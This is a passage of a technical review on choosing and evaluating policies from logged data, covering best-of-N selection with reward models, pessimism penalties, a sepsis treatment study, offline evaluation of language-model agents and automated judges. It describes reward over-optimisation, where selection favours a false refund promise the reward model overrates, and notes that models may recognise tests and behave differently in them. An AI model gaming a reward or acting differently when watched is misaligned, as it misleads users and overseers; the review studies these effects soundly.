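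The system received 100 days of simulated demand for each of 30 products and was judged on costs over the next 30 days. It beat the best of five standard policies on 25 products, or 83%. Without its special training, the same language model did so on 13. The system's average saving was 15.9%, counting only the successful cases. On real retail data, the system beat the standard policies 67% of the time.

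The 83% may be somewhat inflated. Huang and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and report the one with the highest success rate on these 30 products. A later version reached only 67%. If they chose the reported version by those results, the optimizer's curse applies to that choice.

### What a few live trials add

Many organisations can run some live trials, but not enough to test every candidate. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, combine the log with a limited number of trials. Their method starts from an offline estimate ρ of each policy's value and treats it as one noisy measurement. After N live runs with results r₁ to r_N, the combined estimate is

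( ρ/σ_ρ² + (r₁ + … + r_N)/σ_r² ) / ( 1/σ_ρ² + N/σ_r² )

where σ_ρ is the typical error of the offline estimates and σ_r is the spread of results between live runs. If σ_ρ is 0.1 and σ_r is 0.5, the offline estimate has the same weight as 25 live runs. A policy with an offline estimate of 0.75 and an average of 0.60 over 25 runs then gets a combined estimate of 0.675.

The method also uses what it learns about one policy to update similar ones. It measures the distance between two policies by how much their actions differ in situations from the log. The assumed correlation between their values is

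exp( −distance / l )

where l is a fitted scale. Two policies that choose different actions in 10% of situations have a distance of 0.1. With l = 0.5, the correlation is 0.82, so a trial of one says a good deal about the other. The number of trials needed should therefore depend on how varied the policies are, not on how many there are.

The method runs the policy with the highest upper confidence bound at each step and recommends the one with the highest estimate at the end. Konyushkova and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks with up to 256 policies each, using fitted Q evaluation for the offline estimates. They compared it with offline selection alone and with a method that spread live trials evenly and treated the policies as unrelated. On average over 100 repetitions per task, their method overtook both after a few trials and reached the lowest regret. They also report gains on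 real robots.

The model assumes that offline errors are equally large for all policies and independent of one another. The results for D4PG suggest otherwise, because its estimates were too high as a group. If so, the method will probably try overrated policies first. Those trials then show that the estimates were too high, and the similarity measure lowers the estimates for related policies as well, which a purely offline method can't do.

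Whether to try a candidate with little data depends partly on how long the chosen policy will be in use. Suppose the support company starts with estimated success rates of 0.68 for B and 0.65 for C. Trying C on 100 tickets would produce three fewer successes on average than using B. Afterwards, the company switches to C only if C's updated estimate is above 0.68. Being able to switch adds an average of about 0.008 successes per later ticket, so the trial makes up for the lost successes after about 380 more tickets. If the company will handle only 200 tickets, it should use B, which has the higher lower bound. If it will handle thousands, it should first try C, which has the higher upper bound. As results come in, C's interval narrows, and choosing by lower bound and choosing by upper bound more often lead to the same policy.

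Live data can also improve the candidates. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a live budget between training policies further and measuring the results. For each original policy, the method fits a straight line to the values of its recent versions to forecast the next version's value. It widens all the forecast intervals until one reaches above the best value measured so far, then trains the policy whose forecast has the highest upper bound. This stops it from settling too early on a policy that started well but has stopped improving. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest measured value. That value is again likely to be an overestimate if each version had only a few test runs.

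## Penalties on unfamiliar answers when a reward model chooses a language model's output

The methods in the last section choose a policy once and then use it. With a language model, a new choice can be made for every request. In best-of-N selection, the model drafts N answers independently, a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is a score model learned from past judgements, usually pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Nobody judges the new drafts before the choice, so every request is a small offline selection problem.

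### Why more drafts can give a worse answer

More drafts make it likelier that at least one is good. They also make it likelier that one is bad in a way that the reward model mistakes for quality. Suppose that 60% of the support agent's drafted replies are right and score 0.9, and 39.9% are wrong and score 0. The remaining 0.1% promise a refund that the company does not offer, and the reward model gives them a score of 1. Best-of-N returns a right reply if the drafts include at least one right reply and no false promise. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.399^N:

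| N | Right reply | False promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 512 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

At N = 512, the chosen draft is no better for the customer than the first draft. This is the optimizer's curse, but here the error never averages out, because the reward model scores every false promise too high in the same way.

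Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect, called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and found that quality tends to rise with N at first and then fall. Yu, Wu and Block measured it again in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A small Llama model drafted up to 512 solutions to each problem, and OASST, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of similar size.

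### What the divergence limit leaves open

A common way to express how far best-of-N departs from the drafting model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability of being returned divided by its probability in a single draft. If no two answers tie, an answer that outscores a share u of all drafts is N u^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N as in a single draft. The average of ln u for the best of N drafts is −1/N, so the divergence is

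ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

When a reward model picks the best of N answers sampled from a language model, the KL divergence of the chosen answers' distribution from the original model's is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. It equals this limit when no answers tie and can be smaller when some do. Beirami and colleagues analysed this bound in 2024. The limit is 1.84 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.24 at N = 512. It depends only on N, so it holds however bad the reward model is.

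For the same reason, a limit on divergence gives no assurance about the answers that the reward model prefers. A policy that makes the false promise in 20% of its replies and otherwise answers like the drafting model has a divergence of only 0.88 nats, less than half the limit at N = 16. Yet it makes the promise 200 times as often as the drafting model. The divergence stays small because the factor of 200 enters as its natural logarithm, 5.3, and is weighted by the 20% of replies that contain the promise.

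Best-of-N with N = 16 cannot go that far. It can return only answers the model drafts, so no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as before. In the example, this still allows about one false promise for every 63 customers. That may be too many if each one leads to a legal dispute, even though the share of right replies is near its peak.

### Accepting a good answer instead of the top one

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a measure of coverage that reacts more strongly to such cases. For a comparison policy π* and a drafting model π_ref, it is

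C = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the answers y that π* gives to the request x

This coverage coefficient is an average of such ratios, while the one at the start of this report was the largest of them. It is about 41 for the policy that makes false promises in 20% of replies. For a policy that always replies correctly, it is 1/0.6 = 1.67, but it would be 50 if only one draft in 50 were correct.

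Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over ordinary drafts. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every selection method has a regret of at least ¼√(Cε²), however many drafts it uses. For best-of-N, they bound the regret by a constant times

C ln(1/ε) / N + √(Nε²)

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The left-hand term falls as N grows, because the drafts are more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The right-hand term rises, because the selection reaches rarer answers, on which the reward model may be badly wrong. They also construct problems in which the regret really does grow like √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors.

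Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can have more regret than the lower limit for all methods. For every N, there is a problem with good coverage in which its regret is on the order of ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, whereas the lower limit is on the order of 0.01. This gap closes if the largest ratio, and not only the average, is small.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of drafts from the strength of the caution, which a setting β controls:

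1. Draft N answers and score each one with the reward model r̂.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the drafts equals 1.
3. Go through a batch of N drafts in order. Reject any draft that scores below λ, and accept any other with probability (r̂ − λ) / (R_max − λ), where R_max is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted draft. If there is none, return one more draft without selection.

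In the support example with β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.73. The method always rejects ordinary wrong replies, accepts right ones 62% of the time and always accepts a false promise. But it stops at the first acceptance, and right replies are 600 times as common as false promises, so the customer almost always gets a right reply. With plenty of drafts, the outcomes for different values of β are:

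| β | Right reply | Ordinary wrong reply | False promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.1% |

These shares do not change as N grows further. As β increases, the method behaves less like best-of-N and more like a single draft.

The rule comes from maximising the average predicted reward minus β times a penalty equal to (C − 1)/2, where C now measures how far the selected answers depart from the drafting model. The penalty therefore grows with the probability ratio itself, not with its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

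√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

once N is large enough, which means roughly R_max/β drafts. More drafts cannot push the regret above this bound. Setting β to ε/√C reduces it to the order of √(Cε²), which matches the lower limit for all methods. In the example, ε² is 0.007 if a right reply is truly worth 1, so this β would be about 0.065. In practice, nobody knows ε or C for a new request.

A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives weaker protection. It leads to weights proportional to exp(r̂/β), and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a policy can miss the optimal bound for every β. Sampling from this policy in the same way can also require at least exp(R_max/β) drafts. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 drafts, while Huang and colleagues' method needs on the order of ten, before logarithmic factors.

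They tested the method on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH and on college-level multiple-choice questions. With Mistral-7B as the drafting model and N = 8,192, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single draft:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
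| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| Armo-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

The method prevents the losses that the weakest reward model causes, but it gives up some of the gains from the strongest. Huang and colleagues plotted Armo-RM's scores for one GSM8K problem and found that a correct answer scored highest. In such a case, choosing the top-scoring answer is right, and penalizing unfamiliar answers can only make the choice worse.

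The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues report its best β for each case but fix N for best-of-N. Across all the tests, many differences are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. They attribute this to grading every answer as right or wrong. A policy that picks evenly among the right answers then has the same ratio for each of them, so the average ratio equals the largest and, in theory, the new method should have little advantage over best-of-N. Choosing either N or β by accuracy requires graded answers, but a suitable β remains safe if the number of drafts later increases.

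### Subtracting unfamiliarity from the reward

InferenceTimePessimism considers only the scores. If two drafts have the same score, they have the same chance of acceptance, even if one looks like thousands of earlier answers and the other looks like none. Yu and colleagues instead calculate a separate penalty for each draft. They call it caution, because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a reinforcement learning policy for reaching situations in which a network predicts poorly. The penalty works as follows:

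1. The language model drafts answers to the GSM8K training problems. Nobody has to grade them.
2. The reward model processes each answer, and the system records the activations T(x, y) in one of its internal layers.
3. A second, smaller network P learns to predict those activations from the problem and the answer.
4. For a new draft, the squared error of this prediction measures how unfamiliar the draft is.

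The selection then picks the draft with the highest value of

r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Both parts are first rescaled to have the same mean and spread.

Like SPADE's score, this score is not a proven lower bound on the quality of real answers. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting, where answers are normally distributed points, the true reward is linear, and the reward model errs only in directions that don't affect true quality. Real reward models can also be wrong about features that matter, such as whether a step of algebra is valid, and an answer with an invalid step may still look familiar.

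In the main experiments, OASST was the reward model and the penalty network learned only from GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

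On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy as N grew. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but their table shows a small drop from the peak.

MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The penalty transferred to both in that choosing the most familiar draft and ignoring the reward worked best. Combining the penalty with the reward transferred less well. At N = 512 the combination was better than the reward alone, but on both tasks it was worse than the reward alone at its best N. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that giving its score any weight did harm. Yu and colleagues expect a less reliable reward model to need a larger λ, but measuring its reliability on a new task requires graded answers.

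The penalty may work partly by favouring answers in the usual format rather than by recognising errors in the reward. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the marker first out of 1,000 drafts, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct solution with the marker rose from 976th to first. A preference for the usual format would explain both changes. It would also help on any task with a similar format, but it would not catch a wrong answer in the right format.

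The choice of penalty network also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty weight. Larger penalty networks predicted the activations about twice as accurately as smaller ones but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones). The larger networks probably predicted the activations of unfamiliar answers too well to flag them. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore give a worse penalty.

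Yu and colleagues regard InferenceTimePessimism as too cautious because it restrains all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their main experiments do not compare it directly with Caution. Caution still returns the draft with the highest adjusted score, so with a large enough N it can select a draft that fools both the reward model and the penalty network.

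### Choosing treatments for sepsis

Best-of-N can also use a critic fitted to recorded outcomes instead of a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the system chooses one of 25 possible treatments, which combine five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, with five levels of intravenous fluid.

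A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments based on the patient's current measurements. A critic then estimates the value of each treatment. It consists of three networks trained with implicit Q-learning on the records of 4,043 patients, and the only reward is +1 if the patient survives to the end of the stay and −1 if not. Each network makes two value estimates per treatment. The system averages each estimate across the three networks and uses the lower of the two averages as the treatment's value. If the gap between the averages is unusually large, the system discards the treatment, unless this would eliminate all the proposals. It then returns the remaining treatment with the highest value.

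Because there are only 25 treatments, the policy's probabilities have an exact formula. If F is the total proposal probability of a treatment and all those ranked below it, and F⁻ is the same total without the treatment itself, the system returns that treatment with probability

F⁸ − (F⁻)⁸

A top-ranked treatment that the language model proposes 10% of the time therefore has a 57% chance of being selected. The divergence from the proposals is at most 1.20 nats. A reviewer can use the formula to check when the policy would give each treatment. The policy starts vasopressors mainly in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, a sign of poor circulation, which is at least a recognisable pattern.

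It also supplies the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs. On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate, which corrects a score model with reweighted outcomes, was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the new policy, by 0.685 to 0.567.

The doubly robust result depends on very few patients. Its weights are so uneven that the 500 records provide about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones, and a single patient has two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues also had to clip 47% of the probability ratios for single decisions. Some of their other estimates fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. They estimated −1.498 for random treatment and 1.022 for the new policy without the disagreement rule.

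The size of the gain is also hard to believe. In the test group, 15.2% of patients died. Because later rewards count for slightly less, a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% died if stays kept their present average length. Pei and colleagues caution that their estimates are not changes in mortality. The interval does not remove this doubt, because they calculated it by resampling patients without refitting any of the models.

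Fitted Q evaluation avoids the uneven weights, but its error may be nearly as large as the gain. Its estimate for the new policy is 0.118 higher than its estimate for clinicians' treatment, which is 0.567. The doubly robust estimate for clinicians is about 0.10 higher than that, and it should be close to the actual outcomes because it uses equal weights. The agreement between the two evaluations is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q evaluation.

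Comparisons between versions of the system are more informative about its parts. Replacing the language model with a small numerical model that also imitates clinicians gave a fitted Q estimate of 0.711, so the apparent gain does not depend on the language model. Letting the critic choose freely among all 25 treatments gave 0.684, almost the same as the full system, but with 92% of the ratios clipped. Restricting the choice to treatments that clinicians would plausibly give therefore did not lower the policy's estimated value and kept it closer to the records, though not close enough to evaluate it precisely.

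Pei and colleagues also tried the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, with the same language model but a critic fitted to local records. They considered only the vasopressor dose, and mixed the policy with the local clinicians' estimated behaviour to limit the weights. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

The records may also omit the reasons for a treatment, as in the kidney-stone example. The critic uses 20 variables, while the clinician may have responded to a patient's appearance or a scan. The study can therefore identify a policy worth testing, but only a trial with new patients could show that it saves lives.

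## Predicting from logged runs how an untried language-model agent would perform

The sepsis policy in the last section chose among 25 treatments, so a reviewer could calculate how often it would pick each one. But a support agent built on a language model can write any message and call its tools in any order, over many turns. A company may want to predict how a new agent configuration would perform before letting it talk to customers, but the company's log lacks much of what the earlier methods need.

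### What a log of agent runs lacks

Language-model agents rarely repeat an action exactly. If a reply consists of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The log may contain hundreds of replies with the same meaning as the candidate's, but probably none with the same words.

The behaviour policy's probabilities are often missing too. Commercial providers may not reveal them, and the old model may no longer exist. If the old agent always picked the most likely token, its true probability was 1 for the logged reply and 0 for every other, so reweighting the log can't show how other replies would have performed. Companies also change models and prompts over time, so the behaviour policy is usually an unknown mixture. Even with estimated probabilities, the importance weights of whole runs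 can reach 10¹⁵.

The text an agent writes may also differ from the action its controlling program executes. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. An agent that had to throw away an apple wrote that it would go to the garbage can, although it was already there. The game did not accept this command, so the controlling program substituted a valid command with similar wording, which sent the agent to a cabinet. An evaluator must therefore log the executed action and treat the controlling program as part of the candidate. The evaluator also needs the recorded result, because the agent's own comments can misjudge it. In a simulated web shop, an agent wrote that the products did not match the request, but bought one anyway and received the full score.

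### Letting the candidate act in a learned world

Liu and colleagues' method, ADWM, needs no behaviour probabilities. Like MOPO, it learns a world model from the log, but its purpose is to evaluate a finished agent. It works as follows:

1. A network converts each logged observation, such as a web page, into a list of 64 numbers.
2. A diffusion model learns to generate the next list from the history and the latest action.
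3. An adapter converts each list into eight artificial tokens that the candidate can read.
4. A simulated run starts from a logged first observation. The candidate chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and they alternate until the model predicts the end of the run or 30 steps have passed.
5. Another network scores the run, and the average over 32 or 64 runs is the estimate.

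The world model is small, with 7.4 million parameters, and was trained on 256 to 744 logged runs per environment. Each new candidate needs its own adapter. The method also computes gradients through the candidate, so it needs access to the candidate model's internals, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide.

ADWM uses those gradients to steer the simulated observations. Its target distribution over runs τ is

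q(τ) ∝ p(τ) × [ π(a₁|h₁) × … × π(a_T|h_T) ]^α

where p(τ) is the probability of the run under a model of the log, and π(a|h) is the candidate's probability of an action given the history. Liu and colleagues state that with α = 1 and a perfect model of the log, this gives exactly the candidate's own runs. It does not, because p(τ) already contains the behaviour policy's probabilities and the formula never divides by them. If the old agent refunded 5% of tickets and the candidate refunds 80%, the formula gives refunds a share of only 0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 17%.

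In a simulated run, the candidate picks its own actions, so this error does not occur. But the formula still steers the world model toward observations that would leave the candidate confident. A real customer's reply depends on what the agent has already done, not on how confident the agent will be afterwards. If the formula included the missing division, the steering term would be the same for every observation and have no effect. The steering is therefore a heuristic that needs support from experiments.

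### How well ADWM ranks and estimates

The tests used four text environments: ALFWorld, the simulated shop, a science game and a question-answering task with a search tool. For each published agent, Liu and colleagues made five versions that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. They ran every version in the real environment and compared the resulting performance ranking with ADWM's. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was never below 0.67. The next-best method, self-normalised weighting, averaged 0.48.

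Ranking these versions is a weak test because they differ mainly in how often they act at random. Standard fitted Q evaluation, one of the baselines, achieved a correlation of about 0.9 everywhere, whatever the quality of its estimates, because it contains a formula whose value falls linearly as the share of random actions rises. After Liu and colleagues removed this artefact, its average correlation fell to 0.10. ADWM's simulated runs also contain the specified share of random actions, so a model that merely scores random behaviour lower would pass. The most informative comparison combined two differently trained agents at five levels each and gave a correlation of 0.81.

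The correlations also come from estimates averaged over five repetitions. Correlations from single repetitions averaged only 0.34 and 0.38 for the two ALFWorld agents, and one was −0.50. All five repetitions used the same trained world model, so they do not show how much retraining it would change the ranking.

The estimates themselves are far too high:

| Environment and agent | True score, agent alone | Estimate | True score, random actions only | Estimate |
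|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science game | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Web shop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

Both ALFWorld rows evaluate the same random policy, which never succeeded. Its estimates were still 0.541 and 0.778, and they differ because the two world models learned from different logs. In the log used for the higher estimate, agents succeeded in 5.8% of runs. A company that compared 0.778 with that success rate would wrongly replace its agents with the random policy.

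Part of the overestimate may come from the scoring. The main formula adds up predicted rewards, but the published pseudocode keeps the highest score reached in each simulated run. The highest of up to 30 noisy scores tends to be too high, as in the optimizer's curse. Subtracting a margin based on the variation between simulated runs would not correct this, since the runs share the same bias.

In the ablations, removing the part that makes observations depend on the latest action lowered the correlation in the web shop from 0.90 to 0.10. Removing the steering toward confident behaviour lowered it to 0.30. That drop supports the heuristic for ranking, but the test covered only five versions of one agent. Shortening the list of numbers from 64 to 32 completely reversed the ranking. A user could not have detected that failure from the log, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship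 between held-out training losses and the accuracy of the estimates.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the output of the adapter in the shop identified the right page among eight. It did so about 10% of the time, slightly less than chance, so the candidate was probably choosing actions without information about which page it was on. The ranking still looked good despite this, which raises a further doubt.

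ADWM does not flag simulated runs that depart from the logged data. It does not measure disagreement between several world models, as MOPO's successors do, or the distance to the nearest logged run. The diffusion model is designed to generate observations like those in the log, so a run may look familiar even where the real environment would produce something new. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate over steps, that they have no overall error bound, and that they did not test candidates entirely outside the log's support or from a different model family. They suggest using ADWM to rank candidates offline, then doing a small amount of live testing on the best candidates or those hardest to tell apart.

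### Comparing answers by meaning

If the candidate can answer logged prompts safely, an evaluator can examine its real answers. The missing part is then the human rating. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine three inputs: human ratings of the old model's answers, unrated answers from the candidate, and an automated judge that scores both. Their estimate is

V̂ = average judge score of the candidate's answers + Σᵢ wᵢ × (human rating − judge score) of old answer i

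This has the form of the doubly robust estimate, but the weights wᵢ come from distances between texts instead of probabilities. A network first converts each prompt and answer into a point, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass efficiently, then finds the weights that make the old, rated answers resemble the candidate's new ones as closely as possible. Since the weights are free to vary, the most efficient plan sends each new answer to the nearest old one, so an old answer's weight is the share of new answers for which it is the nearest.

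Suppose the judge overrates requests for bank statements by 0.02 and refunds by 0.30, and scores the candidate's answers 0.80 on average. The old agent refunded in 10% of the rated answers, and the candidate does so in 60%. A correction with equal weights subtracts 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048 and gives 0.75. Matching by meaning subtracts 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.188 and gives 0.61. This second estimate is right if the judge's errors depend only on the type of answer.

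The estimate can still be accurate with a poor judge if the judge's errors are similar for nearby texts. Xiang and colleagues prove that it converges to the true value when either the weighted old answers come to match the candidate's or the judge becomes accurate. But Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a "not" may be measured as close in meaning and yet have opposite consequences. If the candidate promises a refund that the company does not offer, the nearest rated answer may be one that promises an ordinary refund, and the correction will be wrong. The distance to that answer would be a natural warning, much like the distance to the tenth-nearest design in SPADE.

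In an artificial test with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated examples, Xiang and colleagues gradually increased the difference between the old and new distributions. OTROPE had the lowest average error throughout. Methods based on probability ratios did badly because almost all the ratios were close to zero, which reduced their corrections to nearly nothing. Xiang and colleagues also report that OTROPE beat the baselines on real evaluation tasks, where its correction helped groups of weaker judges approach and sometimes beat stronger ones.

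OTROPE suits single answers rather than whole conversations. In a conversation, the candidate's second reply depends on how the customer responds to its first, and the log does not contain that response.

### When users chose the model

Even when a log contains many runs of every candidate, its average ratings can be misleading, because users often choose the model themselves. Suppose one model writes short summaries and another writes long ones, and half of all readers prefer each kind. Readers pick the model that suits them and rate its summaries 0.9, but would rate the other model's 0.4. Both models average 0.9 in the log, but either would average 0.65 if everyone had to use it. More entries collected this way would not correct the error, because no reader in the log uses the model that suits them less.

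Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment and reruns of the models supply the missing information:

1. In the experiment, assign models to users at random and record the results.
2. Use these results to estimate r(x, m), the average result of output m for input x.
3. Rerun each model on saved inputs.
4. Score the new outputs with r and average the scores.

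In the example, the experiment shows short summaries to both kinds of reader, so r gives them 0.65. The comparison is valid without the large log, which can only make the estimate of r more precise.

The proof requires that reruns match what the model would produce in use, and that the experiment contained the same kinds of output. It covers only models included in the experiment. The reasoning might extend to an untried model if its outputs were similar to those in the experiment, but a model that behaves in new ways would need its own randomised trial.

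A stricter condition is that nothing unrecorded about the user can affect the output once the input is known. This is plausible for a single answer but not for a conversation, where an impatient customer sends different follow-up messages from a patient one and the agent's later replies depend on those messages. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit the theorem to a single round, which excludes most agents.

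Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log after the experiment, on saved summaries of news articles by 20 models and on saved patches for software bugs. The outputs were real, but they constructed the logs and experiments by resampling them. With 2,000 logged summaries and 20 randomised ratings, the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170, and pooling it with the log gave 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone gave 0.0121, slightly better than the 0.0128 from pooling. The log alone also gave 0.0128 in both cases, so the bias they built in apparently did little harm there.

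On the patches, the best method depended on how success was defined. One method used the log to learn a summary of features such as a patch's size and location. The summary helped slightly when the reward measured such features, but when the reward gave full weight to fixing the bug, the method's regret was 0.04 higher than that of the best alternative. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

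### Valuing a few choices, one turn at a time

Importance weighting becomes workable again if the evaluator ignores the agent's exact words. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studies a deployed health coach that could search the web, run code on the user's health data and send emails. It reduces each of the coach's turns to two choices, which give eight possible actions: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The language model still writes the text.

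Nobody had recorded the probabilities of these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers. With these estimates, at most one of the 350 logged turns had an importance weight above their limit of 50. Users rated 280 of the turns (80%), and the ratings were not missing at random. The doubly robust estimate of satisfaction therefore also gave more weight to rated turns of the kind that users seldom rated.

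Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But this ranking depends on how the combined score weights satisfaction and tool results, which differs between users. On the unweighted measures, always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one for both satisfaction and the objective score.

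The effect also differed between users, which the average did not show. Always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but raised it by 0.53 for those with high literacy and low confidence. The study had only seven participants across four such groups, so at least one group had no more than one person. These results justify checking subgroups in a larger study, but they are not evidence about such people in general.

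Ozolcer and Bae's weights compare choices at one turn, given the conversation so far. The weights do not correct for the different conversations that a new policy would lead to, and Ozolcer and Bae make no claim about long-run value. A company could still use their result to pick a few tool rules for a trial.

### Rerunning production conversations

In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations from a log, remove the old model's reply, and have the candidate model write a new one. They then search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count how often each kind occurs. The method needs no importance weights because the candidate itself produces the replies being studied.

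According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four models of the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at data from its actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is much stronger evidence than a ranking of artificially weakened agents, but the predicted rate can be inaccurate even when the direction is correct.

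The conversations are real, so they also look real to the model. Models increasingly recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them. In OpenAI's experiments, the candidate's reasoning mentioned being tested about as often in the reruns as it later did in production.

In a rerun, only the user's messages and the old agent's earlier replies are observations from the log. The candidate generates a new reply to them, but what would have happened next is unknown. Suppose the old agent asked for a bank statement and the customer sent one. Rerunning the candidate from that point shows how it handles the statement, but it might have refunded the customer at once and never seen one. The candidate's first replies are a fair sample of what it would do with similar customers because the old agent has not yet influenced the conversation, but its later replies come from conversations that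 the old agent shaped. If the candidate uses tools, the evaluator must also simulate the result of each new tool call or run the call safely.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to such conversations. OpenAI has also examined whether these evaluators could apply the same method to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Errors in the automated judge

People cannot read a million replies, so large evaluations depend on automated judges. A judge's small error rates matter when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a candidate misbehaves in 0.1% of replies, and the judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The judge then flags about 1.1% of all replies, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

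Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ask how much of the work a judge can take over within a stated error limit. Their judge gives each run a score for how likely it is to be a success. Runs below a threshold count as failures, and people examine the rest. The procedure for choosing the threshold is:

1. Obtain reliable labels for a set of runs and group the runs by task.
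2. For each of 40 possible thresholds, draw tasks at random with replacement, many times over.
3. In each draw, calculate what share of the rejected runs were really successes.
4. Accept a threshold if this share stays within the limit in all but 0.125% of the draws. This is 5% divided by the 40 thresholds.
5. Use the accepted threshold that rejects the most runs.

Drawing whole tasks is necessary because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one set, 520 runs of 13 computer-terminal tasks contained about as much information as 30 independent runs. On one set of web tasks, a standard certificate that treated runs as independent and set a 20% error limit let the judge decide 98% of cases. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, although the certificate was supposed to keep that share to at most 5%.

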